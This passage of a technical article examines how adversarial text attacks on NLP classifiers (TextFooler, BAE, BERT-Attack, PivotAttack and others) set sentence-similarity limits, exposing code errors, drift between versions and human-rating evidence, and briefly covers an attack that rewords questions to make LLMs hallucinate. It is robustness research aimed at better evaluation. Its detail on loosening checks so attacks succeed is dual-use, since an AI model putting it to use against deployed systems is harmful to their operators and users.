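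Jin's paper gives the number of candidates (50) and the word threshold (0.7), but describes the sentence threshold only as "preset". Later papers quote a sentence threshold of 0.841, which comes from TextAttack. Its developers rebuilt the attack from the released code and explained their settings in the source comments. They found that the original program had left out a division by $\pi$.

Angular similarity is $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings in radians. The original program computed $1 - \theta$ and required the result to be at least 0.5:

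$$1 - \theta \ge 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta \le 0.5 \text{ radians} = 28.6°$$

TextAttack's developers set the threshold to $1 - 0.5/\pi = 0.841$ to keep the same limit with the correct formula, which is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.878.

The omission made the attack much stricter than its nominal threshold. Unrelated texts score about 0.5 on a properly computed angular similarity scale, so a researcher who applied the old code's 0.5 threshold to that scale would place almost no limit on how dissimilar the sentences could be.

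The developers also report that the word threshold in the released code was 0.5, not the 0.7 given in the paper, which lets a replacement lie up to 60 degrees from the original word instead of 45.6. They base this on reading the code and on "some empirical results", which they don't describe. Di Jin, TextFooler's first author, also co-wrote *TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, so the corrections probably aren't a misreading by outsiders. A smaller difference is that step 2 in the TextFooler paper requires the same part of speech, while TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

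### The same omission in BAE

BAE's threshold of 0.936 has the same origin. According to the comments in TextAttack's version of BAE, the BAE paper set a cosine threshold of 0.8, but its code was built on TextFooler's, so TextAttack's developers applied the same correction, $1 - 0.2/\pi = 0.936$.

TextAttack's BAE applies the corrected threshold of 0.936 as a cosine similarity, although it was calculated as an angular similarity. An angular similarity of 0.936 corresponds to a limit of 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees, but a cosine of 0.936 permits 20.6 degrees. The equivalent cosine threshold is 0.980. The comments contain no reason for the change of scale, so it looks like a mistake.

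The idealised encoder of the previous section, which adds up perpendicular word vectors, gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. BAE compares 15 words at a time. If it replaces one of them with a word whose cosine with the original is $c$, the similarity of the two stretches is $1 - (1-c)/15$. A limit of 0.980 requires $c$ to be at least 0.70, while a limit of 0.936 requires only 0.05, which nearly any word meets. Real encoders don't follow this formula exactly, but the looser limit may partly explain why Hauser's raters gave the swaps from TextAttack's version of BAE the lowest marks of the four attacks.

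### The 15-word window

At step 3, TextFooler and BAE score only a 15-word window around the word that has just changed, comparing it with the same window in the other text. The code in TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* centres the window on the changed word, with seven words on each side.

Comparing only a window of words around a swap counteracts dilution. In the idealised model, one unrelated swap in a 234-word film review lowers the cosine to 0.996 if the program compares whole texts, but to 0.933 if it compares 15-word windows. The same $\tau$ is therefore much stricter on any single swap in a long text when the program uses a window.

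The windowed check can allow about as many swaps as the whole-text check, though it prevents the attacker from bunching them together. Suppose the program always compares with the original text, at a cosine limit of 0.878. In the model, the whole-text check then allows 28 unrelated swaps in that review. The windowed check allows only one per window, but swaps eight words apart fall outside each other's windows, so the review has room for nearly 30.

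If a single step changes several words, TextAttack's code centres the window on just one of them, and a developer's comment marks this as unfinished. Insertions also shift the words that follow, so windows at the same position in the two texts no longer contain matching words. Because some versions of BAE insert words, one of its authors raised this problem in an email that TextAttack's developers quote.

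### Texts shorter than the window

TextFooler and BAE effectively switch off the sentence-similarity check for texts of fewer than 15 words. TextAttack's code gives these texts a similarity of 1, so they pass any threshold. BAE's original program used a separate threshold of 0.1 for them, which its author describes as "almost always accepting the new text".

Neither set of comments gives a reason. Jin and colleagues observed that USE scores are more stable for texts longer than about ten words, and they may have wanted to avoid acting on unreliable scores.

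This setting turns off the sentence-similarity threshold for much of the data that researchers use most. Phrases in SST-2 average about 10 words, so most of them probably skip the check. Short film reviews in the MR dataset average about 20 words, and many must fall below 15. For such texts, raising $\tau$ from 0.84 to 0.99 would not change the attack. TextFooler still applies its word threshold to them, but BAE is limited only by its part-of-speech filter and BERT's predictions of which words fit the gap.

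### Comparing with the previous version

The choice of reference text has the largest measured effect of these settings. At step 3, TextFooler compares each candidate with the text just before the current swap, with all earlier swaps included. The prose in Jin's paper describes a comparison with the source text, but the pseudo-code compares with the current version. The released program follows the pseudo-code, as TextAttack's settings and Hauser's account both indicate. BAE's author says that BAE also compares with the current version.

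Under this rule, each swap gets a fresh allowance of 0.5 radians. Take a text of 15 words, so that the window covers all of it. The angles between successive versions can add up:

| Swaps | Largest possible angle from the original | Cosine in that case | Cosine if each turn is at right angles to the drift so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 radians (28.6°) | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 1.0 radians (57.3°) | 0.540 | 0.770 |
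| 3 | 1.5 radians (85.9°) | 0.071 | 0.676 |

After three swaps that each passed a limit of 0.878, the cosine with the original could be as low as 0.07 in the worst case, where every swap turns the embedding in the same direction. The last column uses a milder assumption, that the turns are perpendicular. Unrelated turns are usually close to perpendicular in a space with 512 dimensions. Three swaps at the limit then leave a cosine of 0.68, which is still far below the stated threshold. Three swaps is an ordinary number, since TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in film reviews averaging 20 words when it attacked BERT.

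In longer texts each check covers a different window, so the sum of the steps doesn't bound the change to the whole text. In the idealised model, replacing one of 15 words with an unrelated word always scores 0.933 against the previous version, which passes the 0.878 limit. An attacker could therefore replace every word in the text without a rejection.

Hauser and colleagues measured the effect on BERT classifiers they had fine-tuned on news items (AG News) and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with TextFooler, keeping the word threshold at 0.5.

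| Sentence limit | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Cosine 0.878 with the previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Cosine 0.878 with the original | 24.95% | 49.22% |

The sentence threshold, as Jin's group programmed it, prevented hardly any attacks. Removing it raised the success rate by 3.8 points on news and 0.9 on Yelp. Comparing the altered text with the original, at the same threshold, cut the success rate by 60 points on news and 41 on Yelp. The news classifier's after-attack accuracy would rise from about 14% to about 71%.

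Raising the thresholds had a smaller effect. With the comparison already corrected, Hauser's group raised the word threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and the sentence threshold from 0.878 to 0.90, and attack success fell by a further 17 points on news and 38 on Yelp.

The larger drop on news is consistent with drift being the cause, since attacks that need more swaps have more opportunity to drift. When Hauser's group ran TextFooler on the training texts, 26% of its adversarial examples on Yelp differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News.

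Jin and colleagues ran a similar test in 2019, removing the similarity check from their own attack on BERT. Judging by their accuracies, the attack's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.8% on short film reviews and from 85.0% to 87.7% on long ones. Similarity fell, which they took as evidence that the check was useful. The check did improve the choice of words, but it evidently limited the attack only weakly.

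Their paper also reports the average similarity between the finished texts and the originals, which is 0.57 for BERT on AG News. If that is a cosine, as the paper states, the average angle is about 55 degrees, nearly twice the limit for one swap. But if they computed it with the same faulty function as the threshold, 0.57 means 0.43 radians, or 25 degrees, which is within the limit. The paper doesn't show which function they used, so this number can't serve as independent evidence of drift.

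The original is the right choice of the two reference texts. Jin's group defined an adversarial example in a way that requires the final text to be similar to the original, and comparing neighbouring versions doesn't ensure this. BAE's author proposed the same correction in the email, and TextAttack's version of BAE includes it. TextAttack's version of TextFooler keeps the original behaviour, presumably to reproduce the published attack.

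### Checking during the search or after it

BERT-Attack generated all its adversarial texts without a similarity limit and only afterwards discarded those with low USE scores over the full text, according to one of its researchers in correspondence quoted in TextAttack's source comments.

The same threshold gives different success rates depending on whether it is applied during the search or afterwards. Suppose the minimum similarity is 0.4 and the first successful rewriting of a review scores 0.35. A filter applied afterwards discards it, and the attack on that review counts as a failure. A program that checks during the search rejects the word that brought the score below 0.4 and tries the next candidate, which may fool the classifier and still meet the threshold. Checking afterwards will therefore usually give a lower success rate, partly because the search did not take the threshold into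 account.

BERT-Attack also used a different threshold for each dataset, between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, which contains long film reviews, and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one short sentence follows from another. TextAttack's developers replaced these with a single value of 0.2 and moved the check into the search. They reasoned that a real attacker couldn't derive the right threshold from the training data. Their version is therefore much more permissive on long reviews than the one BERT-Attack describes. The BERT-Attack author who wrote to them said that the USE score "is not a golden metric" and that the group had mainly wanted a comparison with TextFooler.

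### Thresholds by attack

Of the 16 attacks on classifiers listed in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, six require a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences, and five of those measure it with USE. The other ten rely on edit distance, word similarity, a cap on the number of changed words, or a fixed source of synonyms. The table covers five attacks that often appear in comparisons and lists BAE twice.

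| Attack | Sentence threshold and scale | Largest angle at one check | Reference text | Word-level limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (TextAttack) | 0.841 angular | 28.6° | previous version, 15-word window | cosine 0.5 |
| BAE (its author's account) | 0.8, with $\pi$ missing | 11.5° | previous version, 15-word window | none |
| BAE (TextAttack) | 0.936 cosine | 20.6° | original, 15-word window | none |
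| BERT-Attack (TextAttack) | 0.2 cosine | 78.5° | original, whole text | none, but at most 40% of words changed |
| PWWS | none | no limit | none | none, but only synonyms from a lexical database |
| TextBugger | 0.8, scale not stated | 36° or 37° | not stated | five nearest neighbours |

The values for TextBugger, an attack that mainly alters characters within words, come from *ADAPTERS MIXUP* (Nguyen and Le, 2024), which used them to test a defence. The missing scale matters little here because cosine and angular scores are close near 0.8. It would matter more for TextFooler, because TextAttack's overview labels that attack's limit as a cosine, although the program uses an angular score.

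The table shows that an attack's name is a poor guide to how much it may change a text. BERT-Attack's threshold of 0.2 and BAE's 0.936 are not directly comparable, because the first applies to the whole text and the second to 15 words. TextFooler has almost no sentence limit once the reference text is taken into account, although its threshold looks moderate.

Settings also vary between papers that use the same attack. Nguyen and Le ran TextFooler with a word threshold of 0.85, compared with 0.5 in Jin's released code and 0.7 in Jin's paper. At 0.85, a replacement may lie at most 32 degrees from the original word, about half of what the released code allowed. They kept a USE threshold of 0.84 but didn't specify its scale or the reference text. Their TextFooler is a weaker attack than Jin's, so a classifier that holds up better against it isn't necessarily more robust. Their word threshold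 may well be more sensible, since it excludes many doubtful synonyms, but their results aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

Another version of BAE is in a GitHub script, *run textattack*, with a default threshold of 0.8. BAE's paper gives the same number, but the missing $\pi$ in the original program turned it into a limit of 11.5 degrees. Passed to TextAttack without conversion, 0.8 allows angles of up to 36 or 37 degrees, depending on the similarity scale.

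By default, TextAttack's general class for sentence encoders uses a threshold of 0.8 on the cosine scale, compares the altered text with the original, and sets no window, according to TextAttack's documentation. The derived class for USE switches to the angular scale, according to its source code. A researcher who builds an attack from these classes and changes only the threshold to match TextFooler's will therefore still apply a different rule.

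### Attacks of 2026

Some newer attacks have no similarity threshold. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on classifiers that return only a label, without a confidence score. The attack looks for the small set of words that keeps the prediction from changing, then replaces them with neighbours from the same counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses. For each word, it picks the candidate that keeps the sentence embedding closest to the original. It sets no minimum similarity, so it accepts the closest candidate even when all of them are far from the original.

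PivotAttack's limit is on the share of words changed. The cap is

$$h = \min\left(h_{max},\ h_{base} + \frac{B_{rm}}{L}\right)$$

where $B_{rm}$ is the number of queries left, $L$ is the length of the text, and the researcher sets $h_{base}$ and $h_{max}$. For a 100-word text, the second term adds 0.5 to the base when 50 queries remain and 0.05 when 5 remain. A larger query budget thus keeps the cap loose for longer. This ties attack strength to search effort, so giving PivotAttack more queries also permits it to change more of the text. With the cap fixed at 10% of the words, its success against an LSTM, an older type of neural network, fell from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 47.2% on short film reviews. Part of its advantage came from the looser rule.

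Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use USE as a reward. They train the attacking program by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score for each attempt. The score is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{adv} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{sem}$$

where $r_{adv}$ is the drop in the classifier's confidence, $r_{sem}$ is the USE similarity to the original, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. A large enough drop in confidence can pay for a loss of similarity. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a rewriting that lowers the confidence by 0.6 at a similarity of 0.5 earns as much as one that lowers it by 0.3 at a similarity of 0.8. When the trained program attacks, it has a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words) to change and a limit on queries, and it keeps whatever lowers the confidence most. The group then reports USE cosine as one of its measures of quality.

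Q-FAKER, from 2025, also scores its examples after they are finished. Three attacks are too few to represent the field, but they show that some attacks still use USE similarity to choose or grade rewritings, or to train the attack, without enforcing a threshold. An average similarity doesn't show how many examples would meet a threshold. If an attack's examples average 0.85, half may score 0.95 and half 0.75, and a threshold of 0.80 would exclude the second half.

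### What a paper has to state

*TextAttack*, the 2020 paper, blames difficulties in replication partly on "small details left out of the publication". For a similarity threshold to be reproducible, a paper needs to give these details:

- **The encoder**, including the exact released version.
- **The formula and scale** along with the threshold. Adding the largest permitted angle in degrees would expose a missing $\pi$ at once.
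- **The reference text**, whether original or previous version.
- **The stretch of text compared**, and for a window its size, its position, and what happens when one step changes several words.
- **The treatment of short texts**, with the share of test texts that escape the check.
- **The time of the check**, during the search or after it, and whether the search continues when a candidate fails.
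- **The other limits on the rewriting**: the word threshold and the vectors behind it, the number of candidates, the part-of-speech rule, the stop words, and any cap on changed words.
- **The software version**, and every setting that differs from the named attack's usual ones.

Publishing each successful rewriting with its whole-text similarity to the original also helps, because readers can then check whether the finished examples meet the paper's stated limit. Doing this for TextFooler would have revealed the drift.

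## Whether people agree that the meaning is kept

TextFooler's 0.841 and BAE's 0.936 are conversions of settings in old code, so neither number is evidence of what readers accept. A survey is needed to find out whether people think a rewritten text that just passes a similarity limit still means the same as the original. Morris and colleagues ran one in 2020 and used the answers to set new limits, which lowered TextFooler's success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

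### Setting a threshold from people's answers

A calibration of this kind has four steps:

1. Pick several values of $\tau$ and run the attack at each.
2. Show people the original and rewritten texts from a sample of the successful attacks.
3. Ask how far they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").
4. Average the answers for each value, and take the lowest $\tau$ at which the average reaches 4 ("agree").

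Morris's group started with the word limit. They hired judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. The researchers sorted the word pairs by the cosine between their counter-fitted vectors and set the minimum at 0.90, up from 0.5 in TextFooler's released code. This reduced the largest allowed angle between the two words' vectors from 60 degrees to 26.

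They then kept the word limit at 0.90 and ran the attack at sentence limits of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten judges rated each of 100 examples from every run, and the average answer reached "agree" at 0.98.

The 0.98 threshold is specific to the set-up in which Morris's group found it. Their sentence encoder was a BERT model fine-tuned to score similarity, so the number doesn't carry over to USE. Their limit on word similarity had already removed the worst swaps, and with a looser limit the examples that pass 0.98 would probably be worse. An attack that chose gentler swaps than TextFooler would produce better examples at the same threshold. Anyone who changes the encoder, the word limit or the search method should calibrate the threshold again. At the six cents per answer that Morris's group paid, 5,000 answers would cost only about $300.

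The average rating also hides considerable disagreement among the judges. An average of 4 can come from ten judges who all agree that the meaning is kept, or from some who strongly agree and others who aren't sure. For each example, the researchers counted how many of the ten judges gave the most popular answer. This count averaged 5.1 for examples from the original attacks and 5.6 for examples at the 0.98 limit. It would average about 3.8 if the judges chose at random among the five answers.

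### The wording of the question

Morris's group showed people the two passages side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and asked them to respond to the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Mechanical Turk also supplied a ready-made form with answers ranging from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". The group warns against using this form because people tend to call two sentences similar when most of the words match. People who judge this way would rate "the jokes are not funny" and "the jokes are now funny" as highly similar, though the meanings are opposite.

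Hauser and colleagues argue that workers who compare two long documents differing in only a few words won't check the details, and so tend to say the meaning is kept. They showed their own raters only an 11-word fragment with the changed word highlighted.

Raters can misunderstand even a question about meaning. In a trial run, many of Hauser's raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. Apparently they were judging whether both words fit the sentence, as they do in "Today was a good day". Encoders trained on context likewise place opposites close together because they fit the same contexts. The researchers added a note with this example and mixed test pairs in with the real ones, such as "sofa" and "couch", which should pass, and "help" and "hindrance", which should fail. They discarded the work of raters who gave strange answers to the test pairs.

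Neither group reported ratings of the same texts under both wordings, so the size of the inflation is unknown, but it still matters when comparing surveys. Herel and colleagues, for example, asked whether two sentences "have similar meaning", which is an easier standard to meet than preserving the original meaning.

### What strict limits do to an attack

Before they changed any limits, Morris's group had judges rate 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 out of 5 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, where 3 means "not sure". The group suspect that TextFooler did better because it checks sentences with USE. But TextFooler attacked BERT and GeneticAttack attacked an LSTM, so that difference could also have contributed.

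They then ran TextFooler's search with the calibrated limits and a grammar check, a combination they call TFAdjusted. The table compares TFAdjusted with the original TextFooler attack, both run on BERT classifiers. SNLI, like MNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
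| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The ratings rose to about 4, though the rating for Yelp was just below 4. Judges also found it harder to tell the new examples from real film reviews, with their accuracy falling from 69.2% to 58.8%.

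The table doesn't show why success fell. Most of TextFooler's successes may have been invalid, or the new limits may also have blocked valid ones. The paper prints ten randomly chosen attacks on short film reviews, which include examples of both. In one review, TextFooler had changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and under the strict limits the attack on that review failed, as it should. The attack also failed on a review where TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", although many readers would accept that swap. Nine of the ten attacks had succeeded under the old limits. Only one succeeded under the strict limits, by replacing "clever bits" with "clever traits" where TextFooler had used "clever smithereens".

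To see which limit did the most, Morris's group removed them one at a time and measured the success rate again.

| Limit removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence limit (0.98) | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word limit (0.90) | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

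The word limit matters by far the most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence limit of 0.98 still applied. This would be expected if a single swap hardly changes the embedding of a long text. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate rose by almost the same amount on MNLI, whose sentences are short.

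The ablation measures how many attacks each limit blocks, but not how many of those attacks were valid, because nobody rated the examples that reappeared when a limit was removed.

### Counting the valid examples

Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They based this estimate on ratings of single word swaps, and nobody rated the finished texts. For each of four attacks, they had five workers rate each of 100 swaps on a scale from 1 to 7. The workers saw each swap in an 11-word fragment. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree".

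| Attack | Average rating of a swap | Valid swaps | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The workers also rated 100 swaps per attack as word pairs, without the surrounding sentence. PWWS did much better on these, averaging 3.83. Its ratings fell in context because its synonyms come from a list that doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account.

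To get from swaps to attacks, the group call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. If $q$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two swaps, 1.4% with three, and less than 0.1% with five. Nearly all the valid attacks must therefore have changed only one or two words. About 26% of TextFooler's examples on the Yelp training texts changed that few. If half of those changed one word and half changed two, the valid share of all examples is 0.13 × 0.24 + 0.13 × 0.058, or about 3.9%, close to the published estimate.

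Raising $q$ to the power $i$ assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which the group admit is untrue. They expect the estimate to be too high, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable alone.

But the assumption can also err in the other direction. Some texts lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so mild synonyms are enough, while others need drastic changes. Good swaps would then tend to occur together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the validity of two swaps in the same text, the chance that both are valid is

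$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1 - q)$$

At $\rho = 0.3$, this gives 11% for TextFooler instead of 5.8%. In the extreme case, each attack's swaps are either all valid or all invalid. If both kinds of attack change equally many words, 24% of TextFooler's attacks are valid, six times the published estimate. The same reasoning gives only 3% for BAE. Assuming independence therefore matters a great deal for the conclusion about TextFooler but barely affects the one about BAE.

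Ratings of whole texts provide a rough check. In their 2024 pilot study, Zhou and colleagues had people judge finished examples from five attacks. They define their reported figure as the attack success rate that remains after people have removed the invalid examples, though they label it a validity rate in a caption. Dividing this figure by the raw success rate gives the share of examples that people accepted.

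| Attack | Mean USE similarity (out of 100) | Raw success | Success after removing invalid examples | Share of examples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 86.1 | 80.1% | 45.2% | 56% |
| PWWS | 86.3 | 87.6% | 29.0% | 33% |
| Genetic attack (faster variant) | 85.8 | 94.3% | 28.8% | 31% |
| TextFooler | 86.5 | 98.8% | 17.8% | 18% |
| BAE | 86.9 | 99.6% | 11.7% | 12% |

For BAE the two measures are practically equal, because the attack almost always succeeded. For A2T they are 11 points apart.

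Herel's group similarly had five fluent English speakers rate up to 100 examples per attack and dataset on a scale of 1 to 4. The group counted an example as similar in meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5, and they call the success rate after excluding the other examples the "real" attack success rate. Their figures imply that 8% of the examples from TextFooler with USE met this threshold on Yelp, 27% and 39% on two sets of tweets, and 43% on short film reviews.

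These shares are well above the 4% that Hauser's group estimated for TextFooler. The surveys differ in their texts, questions and cut-offs, and a reader may accept a long review despite one poor swap, a possibility the formula doesn't allow for. The 4% estimate is probably too low, but raters in both surveys of whole texts rejected more than half of TextFooler's examples.

### Similar scores, different quality

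In the pilot study by Zhou's group, BAE has the highest average USE score but the lowest share of accepted examples. The five USE averages are within about one point of each other, while the accepted share ranges from 12% to 56%, so average similarity did not predict which attack kept the meaning. BAE probably did worst because the words BERT suggests for a gap include opposites of the original word.

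Averages don't show how many examples miss a given limit. In *R&R*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by requiring a USE cosine of at least 0.95 from all three attacks they compared. Their own attack, also called R&R, rewrites up to a few words at a time and then undoes every edit it doesn't need. CLARE, like BAE, uses a language model to propose replacements. Two raters per example judged on a 5-point scale whether the original and rewritten texts had the same meaning. Other raters saw only the rewritten text and judged whether it belonged to the original class, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for no. The table gives the average meaning rating, with the class score in brackets.

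| Dataset | TextFooler | CLARE | R&R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3.93 (0.90) | 3.75 (0.93) | 4.12 (0.99) |
| MR | 3.30 (0.92) | 2.44 (0.74) | 3.48 (0.85) |
| Question types | 3.25 (0.88) | 3.00 (0.75) | 3.59 (0.89) |
| Hate speech | 3.76 (0.46) | 3.89 (0.81) | 3.59 (0.76) |
| Fake news | 3.58 (not rated) | 3.67 (not rated) | 3.81 (not rated) |

Under the same limit, the fifteen average ratings ranged from 2.44 to 4.12, and only one reached 4. The dataset matters as much as the attack, since CLARE's examples averaged 3.89 on hate speech and 2.44 on film reviews. Each text had only two raters, so small differences may be noise, but a gap that large is unlikely to be. A limit calibrated on news items would therefore be a poor guide to film reviews.

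Rewritings that keep most of a text's meaning may still change its class. On hate speech, TextFooler's rewritings got a fairly good meaning rating of 3.76 but a class score of only 0.46, while on film reviews they got a mediocre 3.30 for meaning and 0.92 for class. Softening one insult can presumably remove what made a tweet hateful and leave most of its content in place, whereas a clumsily rewritten film review can lose a lot of meaning and still be clearly positive. Raters might also have disputed the class of some unaltered tweets, so the attack may not account for all of the low class score on hate speech. Still, a limit that people have calibrated for meaning doesn't guarantee that the label survives, and a survey can ask about both.

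### A different encoder

Herel and colleagues attribute the poor examples to the encoder. They replaced USE in TextFooler with their Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE), the average of seven small classifiers described earlier, and set the cosine similarity threshold to 0.95.

| Dataset | USE: raw success | USE: "real" success | SPE: raw success | SPE: "real" success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
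| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| MR | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

A limit of 0.95 on one encoder can't be compared with a limit on another, but the raw success rates can be used to compare how strict the two checks were. On Yelp these rates differ by only three points, so the checks were about equally strict. Yet people accepted 42% of the examples with SPE and 8% with USE, which is good evidence that a better encoder lets through better examples at the same overall strictness.

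It is less clear how far the gain would extend to other texts. One of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, and the improvement is largest on Yelp, at about five times, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 times on the other three datasets. A large share of the examples also remained invalid. With SPE, the drop from raw to "real" success is more than 50 points on Yelp, although the paper calls it minimal.

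### Valid examples that a strict limit discards

Hauser's group object to choosing the threshold at which people agree on average, because it throws away valid examples with lower scores. They plotted the share of valid swaps against similarity for the 400 swaps their workers had rated in context. The share rose with similarity, but some swaps well below Morris's limits were valid.

The plot is relevant to the 0.90 word limit because both groups measure word similarity by the cosine between counter-fitted vectors. It is not directly relevant to the 0.98 sentence limit, which applies to scores from a BERT encoder, because the plot uses USE scores.

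Later experiments support the objection on both counts. For words, Herel's results allow a comparison of TextFooler with the stricter TFAdjusted when both use SPE. On short film reviews, raters accepted 94% of TFAdjusted's examples and 69% of TextFooler's. But TFAdjusted's "real" success rate was 11.8%, compared with 61.4% for TextFooler. For about half of the reviews, TFAdjusted missed an example that the raters would have accepted. The raters applied the easier standard of similar meaning, so a stricter standard would shrink the gap.

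Zhou and colleagues tightened the limit on USE sentence similarity in four attacks on short film reviews and had GPT-4 judge the results. In their pilot study, the attacks' success rates after GPT-4 removed invalid examples were within seven percentage points of the rates after people removed them.

| Limit | Raw success | Success after removing invalid examples | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
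| Each attack's own settings | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% |
| USE at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% |
| USE at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% |

Raising the limit to 0.95 improved the examples, but a quarter of them were still invalid, and the share of reviews for which the attacks found a valid example fell from 25.6% to 3.5%.

A threshold can admit invalid examples or exclude valid ones. The average rating of the admitted examples measures only the first kind of error. To measure the second, researchers also need people to rate examples below the threshold.

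### Model judges and entailment checks

If embeddings separate valid from invalid examples so poorly, a language model could judge directly whether the meaning is kept. Zhou's group gave GPT-4 about 13,800 original and rewritten texts, and had it explain the difference and rate the match in meaning from 1 to 5. They then trained TinyLlama, a much smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters, to reproduce those ratings, so that an attack could use it at every step.

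GPT-4 gave the same rating as people 72% of the time, and the small model 86%. Both came within one point of people's ratings in 99% of cases, which the paper presents as a sign of high credibility. One point is a wide margin, though, because the average ratings of the attacks in the paper are all below 3, and a judge that always answered 2 would be within one point of every rating from 1 to 3.

A one-point difference also matters a great deal when the rating is converted to a yes or no. TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier on 93.9% of short film reviews, but the success rate drops to 50.3% if only examples that the small model rates at least 2 count, and to 16.0% if the cut-off is 3. A judge's rating therefore needs a calibrated cut-off, just as a cosine does.

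The judge worked much better than USE as a limit inside the search. With a minimum rating of 3, the four attacks succeeded on 52.3% of short film reviews, or 37.8% after GPT-4 removed the invalid examples. GPT-4 accepted 72% of the successful examples, about the same share as with a USE limit of 0.95, but the attacks found nearly eleven times as many valid ones. Some of this advantage may be circular, because the judge was trained on GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 also marked the results. Any example that both wrongly accepted would count as a success.

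The judge also raised the average time to produce a successful example from 2.9 seconds to 34.1. Some of the rewritings it let through are doubtful. One changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing", and another replaced "greatest" with "noblest", giving "the noblest movie ever".

An entailment check asks for a yes or no from the start. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, require entailment in both directions:

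$$\mathrm{Eq}(q, q') = \mathrm{Entail}(q \Rightarrow q') \wedge \mathrm{Entail}(q' \Rightarrow q)$$

The attacks target systems that answer questions from a supplied document, rewording the question $q$ until the answer no longer fits the document. The definition, which requires each text to entail the other, could also serve for classifiers. "The film is long and dull" entails "the film is dull", but not the other way round, so an attacker could not drop "long". Replacing "good" with "bad", which USE handled badly, fails in both directions. The rule is strict, however. Replacing "superb" with "good" would not change the sentiment label, but it would fail too, because a good film need not be superb.

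Sharma's group use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to check entailment. Some of the attacks generate thousands of candidates, too many to check individually. For these attacks, the group keep a minimum cosine similarity during the search and check entailment only on the finished question. The minimum then serves only to save computing time, because the entailment check determines which examples are valid. Setting the minimum too low wastes computing time on candidates that the final check will reject, while setting it too high excludes valid rewordings.

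Two annotators checked the model's judgments on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 for whether two questions are equivalent, and 0.80 and 0.86 for whether an answer fits its document. The model was therefore less reliable at judging whether questions had the same meaning than at detecting answers that don't fit the document, which is the failure the attack was trying to cause.

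## Building a curve of attack success against strength

No similarity threshold $\tau$ cleanly separates the rewritings that people accept from those they reject. Reporting attack success at a single threshold therefore means picking one of several defensible values, and a slightly different value could give a very different result. A curve of attack success against strength avoids this choice by plotting the success rate at every threshold.

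### The procedure in image research

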